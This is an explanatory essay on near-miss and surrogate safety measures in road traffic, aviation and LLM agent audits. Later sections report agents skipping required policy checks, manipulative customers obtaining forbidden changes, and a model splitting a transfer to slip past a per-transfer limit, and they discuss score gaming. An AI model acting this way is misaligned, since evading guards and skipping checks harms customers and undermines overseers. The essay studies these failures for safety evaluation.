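The speeds suggest why the fit predicted too few crashes. All but two of the crashes happened in stop-and-go traffic, while all the usable near-crashes happened at higher speeds. A longer or more precise record of the same near-crashes would not have helped, because the curve described a different kind of event from most of the crashes. Even the other two crashes are hard to reconcile with the fit, since with an expected number of 0.08, two or more would occur about 0.3% of the time.

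Jonasson and colleagues also tested whether other signs of danger were more extreme in near-crashes with a lower TTC. Speed, time spent looking away from the road and variation in braking were not. The only possible exception was the length of the glance in progress as the danger developed.

*Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* concludes that, for this type of event, the recorded crashes have little relevance for increasing traffic safety. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent serious injuries and most of the crashes were bumps in queues. The near-crashes could still lie on a continuum with serious high-speed crashes, but the study had too few serious crashes to check.

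A test on a 2.3-mile stretch of the US-23 highway gave a less clear result. Researchers measured how close 43 drivers came to leaving the road on 117 trips. The fitted curve predicted 12 road departures a year, while the records show an average of 1.8 road-departure crashes a year. Both figures could be right, because many departures end without a crash, but estimating crashes from the curve again requires a ratio of crashes to departures.

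An extreme value fit can replace the crash-to-conflict ratio only when crashes are the most extreme outcomes of the same process that produces near-misses. Crashes caused by late braking may meet this condition, but those in which the driver never sees the hazard probably don't, because the gaps a driver normally leaves don't indicate how often that driver will miss a hazard.

### Risk scores learned from driving data

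TTC and PET use fixed formulas that ignore context, which was part of the trouble at junction D. *Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2021) compared six measures for vehicles following one another, including TTC and the deceleration needed to avoid a crash. It scored each on accuracy, timeliness, robustness and computing time, and none did well on all four. TTC was the quickest to compute but did poorly on timeliness and robustness. A measure based on a probabilistic map of risk around the car was the most robust but the slowest to compute, which is a problem if an agent's training requires computing it at every step.

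Newer measures compare each encounter with what is normal in its context. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) estimates how close road users usually come to each other in a given context. An encounter closer than 100 others in the same context is a conflict of intensity 100. This method accounts for the short gaps that are normal in slow traffic, but it assumes that collisions are the most extreme conflicts, which the 100-Car analysis calls into question.

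Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* that unusual encounters aren't always dangerous either. A common arrangement of vehicles may also be hazardous. If most drivers on a busy motorway tailgate, for example, a score based on what is normal there could rate tailgating as safe.

The researchers train their own score on pairs of moments, one of which is presumably more dangerous. A moment just before a crash or near-crash should score higher than an earlier moment in the same event, and a moment from a dangerous event should score higher than one from ordinary driving. They also make copies of moments with a shorter gap or a higher closing speed, and each copy should score higher than its original. Training adjusts the score until it ranks most pairs correctly.

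Li and colleagues trained the score on 180 dangerous and 129 safe sequences from the 100-Car study and tested it on sequences held back from training. When required to detect at least 90% of the dangerous events, it gave false alarms on an average of about 3% of the safe sequences, compared with 16% to 20% for four existing measures. It also warned earlier, with an average lead time of 4.3 s, compared with 2.9 to 3.5 s for the existing measures. They then tested it on crashes from SHRP 2, which were not used in training, and report that it again outperformed the existing measures.

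This test uses real crashes, but it is easier than detecting danger in daily driving. The safe sequences excluded any braking harder than 1.5 m/s², so the score was tested only on separating dangerous events from calm ones. Dangerous events are also far rarer on the road than in the test. If one sequence in 10,000 were dangerous, a false-alarm rate of 3% would mean about 300 false alarms for each real event. The score also only ranks events by danger, so a designer can't convert it into an expected number of crashes without crash data.

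### Using the estimate as an agent's constraint

A designer could skip the choice of margin and limit the estimated crash probability itself. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do something similar in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). To the usual average cost they add an allowance for bad episodes, calculated from an extreme value curve fitted to the costs above the average:

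average cost + allowance for the extreme ≤ limit

An agent with an average cost of 15 meets the usual constraint when the limit is 25. If the method adds an allowance of 12 for the agent's worst episodes, the total is 27 and the agent has to become safer. In simulated navigation tasks, the method quickly brought the cost under the limit and kept it there, and its agents earned about as much reward as those trained with Constrained Policy Optimization.

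The agent's behaviour changes throughout training, so Gao and colleagues refit the curve at every update and limit how far the policy can move in one step. As the agent becomes safer, it produces fewer extreme costs, which makes the curve harder to fit. When they used only the latest episodes, single extreme values swung the estimate, so they also use older episodes, reweighted by how likely the new policy is to take the same actions.

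Their curve describes total costs per episode, which the agent incurs often enough to measure. A crash estimate has to extrapolate beyond the data, and training tends to favour agents for which that extrapolation is too low. Suppose every version of an agent has a true shape of −0.10, as in the first row of the earlier table, and the estimates have a standard error of 0.1. About one version in six will then get an estimate of −0.20 or lower, which gives an estimated crash probability of zero. A designer who keeps the version with the lowest estimate will tend to pick one of these, although all of them crash once in 1,000 hours. An optimiser that follows the estimate from update to update selects in the same way.

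Training can also make near-misses a poor predictor of crashes. Suppose an agent learns to keep a comfortable gap from every cyclist it detects, and the curve refitted after training ends at a PET of 0.4 s, so the predicted crash probability is zero. But the agent fails to detect a cyclist once every 2,000 hours on average, and half of those failures end in a crash. A 500-hour sample has a 78% chance of containing no such failure, so a fit to that sample would usually not reflect the actual rate of one crash per 4,000 hours.

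A fixed threshold taken from an earlier fit avoids the moving estimate, but it describes how the agent drove before training. Checking the threshold requires new data after each change to the agent. If an agent needed three to six weeks of observation, as Songchitruksa and Tarko's junctions did, a developer who updated it every week would never have a current estimate from real roads. A simulator can produce weeks of driving in hours, but the curve then depends on how simulated road users behave in their closest encounters, which have the fewest real recordings for comparison.

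## Margins as rules and scores in deployed vehicles and aircraft

Engineers and regulators often have to choose a margin long before anyone can reliably estimate the probability of a crash. In aviation, designers test collision avoidance systems by counting near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) cites an estimate from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that about one NMAC in ten ends in contact. The early Swedish ratio for road traffic was one crash per 100,000 serious conflicts, so an NMAC is a far closer surrogate for a collision than a serious traffic conflict is.

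### A near-collision as the main cost

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. It first gives a traffic advisory, a spoken "Traffic, traffic". If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or hold a certain vertical speed. Engineers wrote the TCAS rules by hand over decades.

Its intended successor, ACAS X, looks up its advisories in a table computed in advance. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes an early version, which treats collision avoidance as a Markov decision process without the separate cost limit of a constrained one. A single sum covers both safety and convenience, and the system chooses the advisories with the lowest expected total.

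| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| NMAC | 1 |
| First advisory | 0.01 |
| Reversing an advisory, such as from climb to descend | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

The table assigns no cost to a collision itself. Its main cost is a fixed one for breaching a margin, so a pass at 90 ft counts as much as a direct hit, and a pass at 110 ft has no cost. One NMAC has the same cost as 100 advisories. If one NMAC in ten ends in contact, the designers are in effect accepting up to 1,000 advisories to prevent one collision. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose the costs somewhat arbitrarily, except that they made the cost of an alert low compared with that of an NMAC.

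In the simplest version, the state consists of the height difference between the aircraft, their two vertical speeds, the time until they are closest horizontally, and the current advisory. Dividing these into steps gives 8.7 million states. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where the penalty for each state is known, and works backwards one second at a time. For each state and each possible advisory, it adds the penalty for the advisory to the average penalty for the states that could follow, weighted by their probability. It then records the advisory with the lowest total for each state in the table.

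Suppose that in some state the chance of an NMAC is 3% without an advisory and 0.5% if the pilots climb. The expected penalty is 0.03 without an advisory and 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015 with a climb advisory, so the system issues the advisory. If the chances were 0.8% and 0.1%, the penalties would be 0.008 and 0.011, and the system would issue no advisory. These figures omit the small reward for each second without an advisory. Because future movements are uncertain, a predicted miss of 150 ft still carries some chance of an NMAC. The system therefore leaves some room beyond the 100 ft threshold, even though the NMAC penalty applies only within it.

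The method produces some sensible behaviour that nobody programmed. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height, the system waits a little before alerting, because it will soon be clearer which one will pass above the other. The method can also turn a simplification in the model into dangerous behaviour. The early model assumed that pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond. Under that assumption, an alert in the last five seconds could not help, so the system gave none and avoided the penalty for alerting. Later versions allow for a range of response times, including short ones.

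### Safety studies of ACAS X

Pilots stop obeying an alerting system that interrupts them too often. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) found that most TCAS resolution advisories in the United States came during normal, safe flying. About half involved aircraft passing each other with a planned 500 ft of vertical separation in good visibility.

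In simulations, ACAS X had a 47% lower collision risk than TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts. But on approaches to parallel runways it gave 2,783 more alerts than TCAS, an increase of more than a third. The model of aircraft movement did not include parallel approaches, so ACAS X treated two aircraft descending side by side as a possible conflict. Experts had already completed six rounds of testing and adjusting the system. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes further tuning to make ACAS X's advisories acceptable to pilots as well as safe.

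Later studies of ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, found smaller safety gains. The NTSB cites US studies in which ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% and reduced alerts by 65%. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* reports a safety gain of 16% to 24% over TCAS when pilots follow their advisories, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcasts its position. The studies used different versions of the system and different simulated traffic, so the figures are not directly comparable.

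The "collision risk" in the 2012 study is the risk of a near mid-air collision (NMAC), not of contact. If ACAS X changed the share of NMACs that end in contact, the real safety gain could be larger or smaller than the simulations suggest. This can't yet be checked against service records. The technical standard for ACAS Xa was ready in 2018, but in January 2026 the NTSB reported that no operational system had been deployed.

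### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On January 29, 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport when it collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The jet was approaching runway 33, and the helicopter was following a published route along the river. The route's ceiling in this area was 200 ft. A helicopter at that height over the eastern shore would have been about 75 ft below a jet on the normal approach path, and closer if it flew further out over the water. Both pilots could therefore follow their instructions and still be within the vertical limit for an NMAC. The route also had no defined side boundaries. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which designs such routes, relied on pilots to see and avoid each other.

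The jet's TCAS gave a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision. The airline trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and no resolution advisory followed, because TCAS blocks these below 900 ft during descent. Engineers set this limit to prevent nuisance alerts, since aircraft waiting on the ground could then set off advisories in landing aircraft. Newer transponders transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limit.

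Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter many times with small variations. When TCAS could give resolution advisories down to 300 ft, the risk of an NMAC fell by more than 65%. With ACAS Xa and the same 300 ft limit, it fell by more than 90%. Under its current standard, however, ACAS Xa has TCAS's current limit and would have given no resolution advisory either. The simulations assumed that pilots obey every advisory within five seconds. They covered only one encounter, so they don't show how many needless go-arounds a lower limit would cause at other airports.

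### Years of recorded close encounters

The airport handled 944,179 commercial flights (counting take-offs and landings) between October 2021 and December 2024. The table shows how often an airliner and a helicopter came close to each other in that period. The last column is calculated from the NTSB's counts, and the first row includes the encounters in the second and third rows.

| Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Encounters | Average per month | One encounter per |
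|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile (6,076 ft) | Under 400 ft | 15,214 | 390 | 62 flights |
| Under 600 ft | Under 400 ft | 210 | 5.4 | 4,500 flights |
| Under 1,500 ft | Under 200 ft | 85 | 2.2 | 11,100 flights |

None of these rows uses the NMAC definition, so the one-in-ten estimate can't be used to convert their counts into expected collisions. Many of the 15,214 encounters may have been uneventful passes in which the helicopter's pilots could see the airliner. The 85 closest encounters, all of which happened while the airliner was arriving, are harder to dismiss.

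These counts come from an analysis made after the accident. The radar data already existed, but nobody was using it to track how often aircraft came close to each other at this airport. Price (2026) adds, in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, that there was no standard definition of a close encounter. Without one, an analyst could not easily compare airports or tell whether close encounters at one airport were increasing.

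The FAA and the airlines did track resolution advisories, and the rate near the airport was reassuring. Aircraft there received 13.9 per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, and the airport ranked 114th out of 257. But the 900 ft limit, which prevented nuisance alerts, also blocked these advisories on the last part of the approach, where aircraft crossed the helicopter route. The statistics therefore left out the most dangerous encounters. Traffic advisories continued at lower heights, and airlines' records from 2021 to 2024 contain 5,328 of them involving helicopters, compared with 78 resolution advisories. About half of the airliners using the airport did not save their traffic advisories.

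An automated FAA system flagged risky encounters for human review. It produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and the reviewers classified none as an NMAC. The NTSB found that these reviews were subjective and mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. A very close pass could be legal if the helicopter's pilots had said they could see the airliner.

The people who could have used this information also didn't always get it. PSA Airlines had no access to the radar-based counts. The Army did not collect flight data from its helicopters for safety analysis, and its reporting system contained no near-misses for the area. The pilots of a helicopter without TCAS may never learn that it set off an advisory in an airliner. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after investigators told it about its part in such events.

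After a near-collision between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, air traffic controllers at the airport formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing the part of the route next to the airport. Members recalled getting little response from senior FAA management. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused, saying hotspots are for movements on the ground. The NTSB's statement of probable cause includes the placement of the route and the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations.

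An investigation starts with a collision and looks back, so the count of 15,214 close encounters doesn't by itself show that such encounters predict collisions. If 20 airports each had 390 close encounters a month and one of them had a collision, investigators there would find a long record of warnings, but the other 19 airports would have similar records. Researchers would also need the same count at airports without a collision. The report has more direct evidence that the separation built into the route was too small, because that follows from the geometry.

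The NTSB recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. This would supply the missing comparison, but it would also require the FAA to choose a threshold. Thresholds of one nautical mile and 600 ft give very different numbers of events to investigate.

### Following distances and cut-ins under UN rules

Road regulators have written margins directly into law. UN Regulation No. 157, which countries adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways without the driver's constant attention. It originally applied up to 60 km/h, and an amendment in 2022 raised the maximum to 130 km/h. At lower speeds, it sets a minimum gap to the vehicle ahead:

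| Speed (km/h) | Minimum time gap (s) | Minimum distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 1.4 | 15.6 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 26.7 |

Because the rule uses a time gap instead of time to collision (TTC), it also forbids tailgating at equal speeds. The 26.7 m gap at 60 km/h is between the 13 m and 33 m that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would require under the first two sets of braking assumptions in the earlier table.

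If another driver pulls into the gap, the automated car must restore the distance at the next opportunity, and it may brake harshly only in an emergency. A rule requiring the full distance at all times would make the car brake hard whenever somebody changed lanes in front of it, which would endanger the cars behind.

For dangerous cut-ins, the regulation combines a margin with an outcome constraint. The automated car must avoid a collision with a slower vehicle that cuts in at a steady speed, provided that the vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s and that:

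TTC at the cut-in > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The first term is the TTC at which steady braking at 6 m/s² just avoids contact, and the 0.35 s allows for a delay before full braking. If the automated car is closing at 10 m/s, the limit is 10/12 + 0.35 = 1.18 s, or 11.8 m. The car must avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in 13 m ahead. If one cuts in 10 m ahead, this clause does not require the car to avoid the collision, but it must still try to reduce the harm. The margin here determines which crashes count as a failure of the system, rather than how the car should drive.

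This division depends on the assumed braking. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs a TTC of 10/8 + 0.35 = 1.6 s at the same closing speed. A car that drives as if it could always brake at 6 m/s² would then hit vehicles it was required to avoid.

Regulation 157 also requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents after the cars are sold and to report critical ones, such as collisions, to the authority that approved the system. The UN's broader regulation on automated driving systems, which a UN working party approved in draft in January 2026, relies less on fixed distances. It requires manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and to monitor and report on the system's safety in service. This suits vehicles that drive in cities, where no single table of distances could cover cyclists,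 junctions and parked vans. But it leaves more to the judgement of the manufacturer and the authority, and the airport's 874 reviewed reports show how much can depend on such judgement.

### The Tempe crash

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself with a safety operator at the wheel. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the car's software did.

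| Time before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s to 2.7 s | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | Switched to "other", partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Switched back to "bicycle", in the car's path, and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 s | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

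The system used a sequence of positions to work out where an object was heading. Each time it changed the object's classification, it discarded the earlier positions and started again. It therefore predicted at times that Herzberg was standing still or moving along the next lane, although she was walking steadily towards the car's path. The software also did not expect pedestrians to cross the road except at marked crossings. It had detected her in good time, but any margin it calculated from her predicted path was wrong.

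Uber's developers added the one-second delay because they were concerned about false alarms, in which the car would brake hard or swerve for a hazard that did not exist. When the system detected an emergency, it waited a second before responding so that it could check the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It then braked hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

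The car had no time to spare for this delay. It was travelling at about 19 m/s, so steady braking at 19/(2 × 2.6) = 3.7 m/s² from 2.6 s before impact would have stopped it in time. At 1.2 s it needed 7.9 m/s², more than the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed the system to use. By then hard braking could only have reduced the impact speed, and the system was designed not to brake hard for that purpose. Treating a collision as a yes-or-no outcome removed the reason to make it less severe.

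The operator was the remaining safeguard, but she had been looking down at her phone and took hold of the steering wheel only just before the impact. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. In simulations by Volvo, which built the car, the factory-fitted system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay.

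TCAS and the Uber car both withheld a protective response to avoid false alarms, and investigators could trace how this contributed to deaths in both cases. These findings prove that such a rule can be dangerous and identify the part of the design that needs to change, but they don't show whether the rule causes more harm than it prevents. To judge Uber's delay, an engineer would need to know how often it prevented needless braking and how often that braking would have led to a rear-end crash. If the system had 10,000 false alarms for every real emergency and one needless stop in 5,000 injured somebody, removing the delay would cause two injuries for each emergency it helped with. Crash reports leave out the false alarms needed for this comparison. In Tempe, the better remedy was to improve the tracking, which would have reduced both false alarms and missed hazards.

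### Tesla's Safety Score

Scores for human drivers show what happens when people know the margins that someone is measuring and have a reason to improve them. Tesla introduced its Safety Score in September 2021 to choose which owners could try a test version of its driver-assistance software. At first, only those with a score of 100 got access. The original version counted five things:

- forward collision warnings per 1,000 miles
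- hard braking, as the share of braking time above 0.1 g that was also above 0.3 g
- aggressive turning, measured in a similar way
- unsafe following, as the share of time close behind another vehicle when the gap was under 1 s
- Autopilot switching itself off after the driver ignored warnings

Tesla published the formula, which first predicts a collision rate and then converts it to a score:

predicted rate = 0.683 × 1.014^W × 1.127^B × 1.020^T × 1.0014^F × 1.318^A

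score = 115.4 − 22.5 × predicted rate

Here W is the number of warnings per 1,000 miles, B, T and F are the percentages for braking, turning and following, and A is 1 if Autopilot switched itself off and 0 otherwise. A driver with no faults scores 100. If 2% of the driver's braking is hard, the predicted rate rises by 27% and the score falls to 96. If the driver instead follows too closely 30% of the time, the rate rises by only 4% and the score falls to 99.

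Tesla derived these weights from data on its cars, so they reflect how well driving behaviors predict crashes, not whether changing those behaviors prevents crashes. An attentive driver who goes through a light as it turns red to avoid braking hard gets a better score but drives more dangerously.

In autumn 2021, news outlets described Tesla drivers who said they had gone through amber lights or rolled past stop signs because braking would have lowered their score. Others drove extra miles on empty roads to raise their average. A trained agent could find the same kinds of gaming, although the drivers did it knowingly. The braking measure is the share of firm braking that is hard, so a driver could also improve it by adding many unnecessary stops at 0.2 g without making fewer hard ones.

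We can't tell from such anecdotes how common gaming was, because nobody counted the drivers who responded by leaving longer gaps. Tesla has since revised the score several times, adding factors such as late-night driving and excessive speeding. These additions make some tricks harder, but a driver can still exploit whatever the current version leaves out, just as the original score would not have recorded a missed stop sign.

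Car insurance provides better evidence on whether scoring reduces crashes. Many insurers offer a discount to customers who let a device record their driving. In *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* (2019), Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu found that drivers in one such programme reduced their daily hard braking by an average of 21% after six months. Because hard braking was part of the score, this shows that drivers responded to the incentive, but it doesn't show that they had fewer crashes.

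*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) uses insurance claims to estimate that drivers were about 30% safer while an insurer was monitoring them than when it was not. This is evidence of validity under intervention, because it measures harm instead of the score. However, the estimate covers the whole programme. Drivers who know they are being watched may also use their phones less or take more care at junctions, and the claims data cannot separate those changes from the effect of gentler braking. An automated agent would respond only to what its training signal measures, so a similar score might not make it 30% safer. A Tesla owner in 2021 also had a much stronger reason than an insurance customer to avoid braking at an amber light, because the owner could lose access to the software, while a customer who brakes hard once loses only a small part of a discount.

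## Near-miss audits of software agents

Auditors of software agents record a near-miss when an agent skipped a required check but the result was right anyway. They count skipped checks because they have no distance from failure to measure. A booking database, for example, has no state halfway between a correct cancellation and a wrongful one.

Besides the airline cancellation described earlier, Rabinovich and colleagues give the example of a patient who asks a clinic's assistant to book an appointment. The patient gives a customer number and says they are a Gold member, a status that lowers the price. Nearly every agent calculates the payment without looking up the membership, and the price is still correct if the patient is a Gold member.

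A skipped check is in one respect better evidence of danger than a short gap in traffic, because the chance of harm equals the chance that the unchecked fact is false, unless another part of the system catches the error. If one patient in 50 overstates their membership, 100 unchecked bookings should include about two wrong prices and 98 near-misses. More patients may overstate their membership once they learn that the assistant does not check it.

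### Replaying a written policy

The audit by Rabinovich and colleagues builds on ToolGuard, a program that turns a company's written policy into code. It works in five steps:

1. A language model turns each rule into guard code for the tool that the rule restricts. For the 24-hour cancellation rule, the code fetches the reservation, compares the booking time with the current time and returns true or false.
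2. The audit goes through the record of a finished conversation and stops at each mutating tool call, such as a cancellation.
3. It runs the guard code for that call and notes which facts the code has to fetch.
4. It searches the earlier part of the record for a call that fetched the same facts. Equivalent calls count. An agent can confirm that a flight is available by requesting its status or by searching for available flights on the route.
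5. If no earlier call fetched the facts and the final database is correct, the audit records a near-miss.

Statements by the customer don't count as evidence. ToolGuard can also run the same code before an action and block the action, but here the researchers ran the code only afterwards.

The search in step 4 is easy to get wrong. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs from two agents by hand and found near-misses in 7% of each agent's runs. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched these labels exactly. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near-miss, but about 60% of its alarms were false, which would have raised the measured near-miss rate to 17–20%. Rabinovich and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4's code for their main results. They chose it using the same runs, which contained only about 28 near-misses and were labelled by one person, so it may be less accurate on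 other agents.

The main test used 50 airline tasks with a simulated customer. Six models attempted each task four times, for 200 runs per model. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Failed runs | Policy violations | Runs with mutating calls | Near-misses, share of runs with mutating calls | Near-misses, share of passing runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat | 48.0% | 12.0% | 98 | 17.3% | 16% |
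| Kimi K2.5 | 27.0% | 19.5% | 97 | 14.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.9% | 20.5% | 85 | 14.0% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.5% | 22.0% | 116 | 12.1% | 12% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 39.9% | 18.2% | 93 | 8.6% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.1% | 20.7% | 144 | 8.4% | 16% |

Near-misses occurred in 8% to 17% of runs with mutating calls. The ranking of the models is much less certain, because the gap between GPT-5 chat (17 near-misses) and GPT-oss-120b (8) could be due to chance.

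The ranking also depends on the denominator. A near-miss requires a correct result, so a model that often fails has fewer chances to record one. Qwen2.5-72B has the lowest rate in the fifth column, but its rate as a share of passing runs is close to the highest. Rabinovich and colleagues advise caution about this model because it made changes too readily, even when the policy forbade them. A developer who chose the agent with the fewest near-misses could choose one that fails more often.

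Agents skipped some checks far more than others. Most often, they moved a reservation to new flights without confirming that the flights were available. The researchers had added a flight-status tool for this check because the benchmark lacked a direct way to make it. In other cases, agents used the payment method on the original reservation without checking that it was still in the customer's account.

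### Guards on single actions and guidance through the workflow

One remedy is to check each action before it happens and block those that break the policy. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compared this approach with a broader one, using GPT-5.4 as the agent and a second language model to supervise it in both cases. The single-action guard, PolicyGuard, reads the conversation whenever the agent proposes a mutating call, compares the call with a checklist, and either passes it or blocks it with an explanation. The workflow guide, PolicyGuide, turns the policy into a flowchart and tracks each request's progress through it. Before each reply to the customer, it tells the agent which required step comes next.

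The researchers measured near-misses per call instead of per run. In passing runs of tasks where the policy allowed a change, they counted the executed mutating calls that lacked at least one required look-up. The other rows of the table give the share of runs that passed and the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Measure | Plain agent | Single-action guard | Workflow guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-misses per call, airline | 25.4% | 32.5% | 15.6% |
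| Near-misses per call, retail | 47.6% | 47.3% | 34.7% |
| Airline runs passed, agent had to refuse | 86.5% | 100% | 97.9% |
| Airline runs passed, agent had to make a change | 43.3% | 44.2% | 58.7% |
| Successful attacks by manipulative customers, airline | 20.0% | 12.5% | 8.7% |

With the single-action guard, the agent passed every airline run in which it had to refuse a change, but its near-miss rate rose from 25.4% to 32.5%. The rise may well be chance, since each rate comes from only about 45 passing runs and the retail rates with and without the guard are almost equal.

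Blocking violations does not necessarily reduce near-misses, because the policy allows the action in a near-miss. The customer really did book this morning, so a guard that checks whether the cancellation is allowed can correctly let it through, perhaps without making the agent look anything up.

Another limitation is that the guard runs only when the agent proposes a mutating call. By then, the agent may already have skipped a step or taken one out of order. Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect verifier can guarantee that the agent follows the whole procedure only if it runs before every action that could be the agent's first departure from the procedure. In their telecom tasks, the agent has to diagnose a fault before suggesting a fix, but the customer often makes the fix on their own phone, so the agent makes no mutating call and the guard never runs.

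On the same telecom tasks, the near-miss rate depended heavily on the auditor's list of checks. The look-up audit found no near-misses for any of the three systems. Two of the researchers also wrote out the required steps in order and checked the passing runs against them. The plain agent had followed the whole procedure in 28 of its 79 passing runs, the guarded agent in 21 of 88 and the guided agent in 90 of 142. Most of the plain agent's successes therefore involved a procedural lapse that the look-up audit could not detect.

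A rate among passing runs can also mislead in the other direction. Another version of the agent had the flowchart in its instructions but no outside verifier. It followed the procedure in 63 of its 78 passing runs, a higher share than the guided agent's. But out of all 160 runs, the guided agent passed and followed the procedure in 90, compared with 63 for this version.

The attack results give a rough test of whether near-misses indicate danger. Simulated customers made false claims to obtain forbidden changes, in 80 attempts per system. The guarded agent looks the most exposed of the three when judged by near-misses, but about 10 attacks succeeded against it, compared with about 16 against the plain agent. The difference could be chance, or the guard may catch some lies that the agent does not check for itself, which an audit of the agent's look-ups would not show.

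### Attempted and completed violations

A forbidden action blocked by a guard is closer to harm than a skipped look-up that happened not to matter, because the agent has already tried to do the harmful thing. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) counted blocked attempts in a simulated bank. The bank's policy limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum into several transfers.

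The researchers gave two older models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, the same requests under three conditions. In the first, the model had no tools and could only reply in text. In the second, it could make transfers, and the software recorded violations but allowed them. In the third, the software blocked violations. The researchers ran each type of request 50 times in each condition.

Yu and colleagues report that, for requests that required some arithmetic before the transfer, Llama attempted a violation in 82% of cases in the condition that blocked violations and completed one in 41% in the condition that allowed them. They conclude that blocking had concealed nearly half of the agent's unsafe behaviour.

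That reading is doubtful because blocking can't explain a lower rate in the condition where the software blocked nothing. According to the paper, the model received the same information in both conditions and ran without random sampling, so it should have broken the rule about equally often in each. The sample sizes suggest a simpler explanation, that the lower rate was calculated over both conditions combined. The paper gives a total of 100 runs for this comparison, which matches the combined total. If 41 completed violations were divided by all 100 runs, the calculation included 50 runs in which no violation could be completed. Dividing by the other 50 gives 82%, the same as the attempt rate.

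Distinguishing attempts from completed violations is still useful. If a block works perfectly, completed violations stay at zero however the agent behaves, so a developer can detect that the agent has become more dangerous only by looking at its attempts. If the block instead misses one attempt in 100, an agent that attempts a forbidden transfer in 82 of 100 runs will complete about 0.8 transfers per 100 runs. Cutting the attempts to 8 would reduce this to 0.08, provided the remaining attempts are no harder to catch.

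Some attempts are harder to catch. One model refused to move $2,000 as a text-only chatbot because of the transfer limit, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had tools. The policy forbade splitting the amount this way, but a filter that checked only the size of each transfer would have allowed both.

### Whether missing checks predict failures

Rabinovich and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's rate of violations and its rate of near-misses. GPT-5 chat had the fewest violations and the most near-misses. If most violations came from skipped checks, the two rates should rise together, since a skipped check would lead to a violation or a near-miss by chance. Six models are too few to rule out such a relation, but the result suggests that many violations have other causes.

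*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of runs. It tests agents on 75 administrative tasks in health care and gives them a handbook of 1,290 documents. In each of 6,750 runs, the agent needed certain policies to reach the correct answer, and the researchers calculated what share of them it had opened.

| Type of task | Policy read, passing runs | Policy read, failing runs | Passing runs | Failing runs |
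|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolling patients in care programmes | 82.3% | 62.9% | 147 | 2,103 |
| Reviewing requests for an insurer | 26.3% | 21.0% | 419 | 1,831 |
| Requesting approval for a clinic | 2.5% | 1.5% | 298 | 1,952 |
| All | 27.6% | 29.5% | 864 | 5,886 |

Passing runs had read slightly less of the relevant policy than failing runs overall, but more within each type of task. Chen and colleagues attribute this reversal to the clinic tasks, where the correct path cites policies by codes that agents rarely open. Based on the counts, the enrolment tasks seem a more likely cause. Agents read the most policy in those tasks and also failed them most often. Enrolment tasks supplied 36% of the failures but only 17% of the passes, which raises the average amount read in failing runs. A developer who pooled all three types could conclude that reading the policy doesn't matter.

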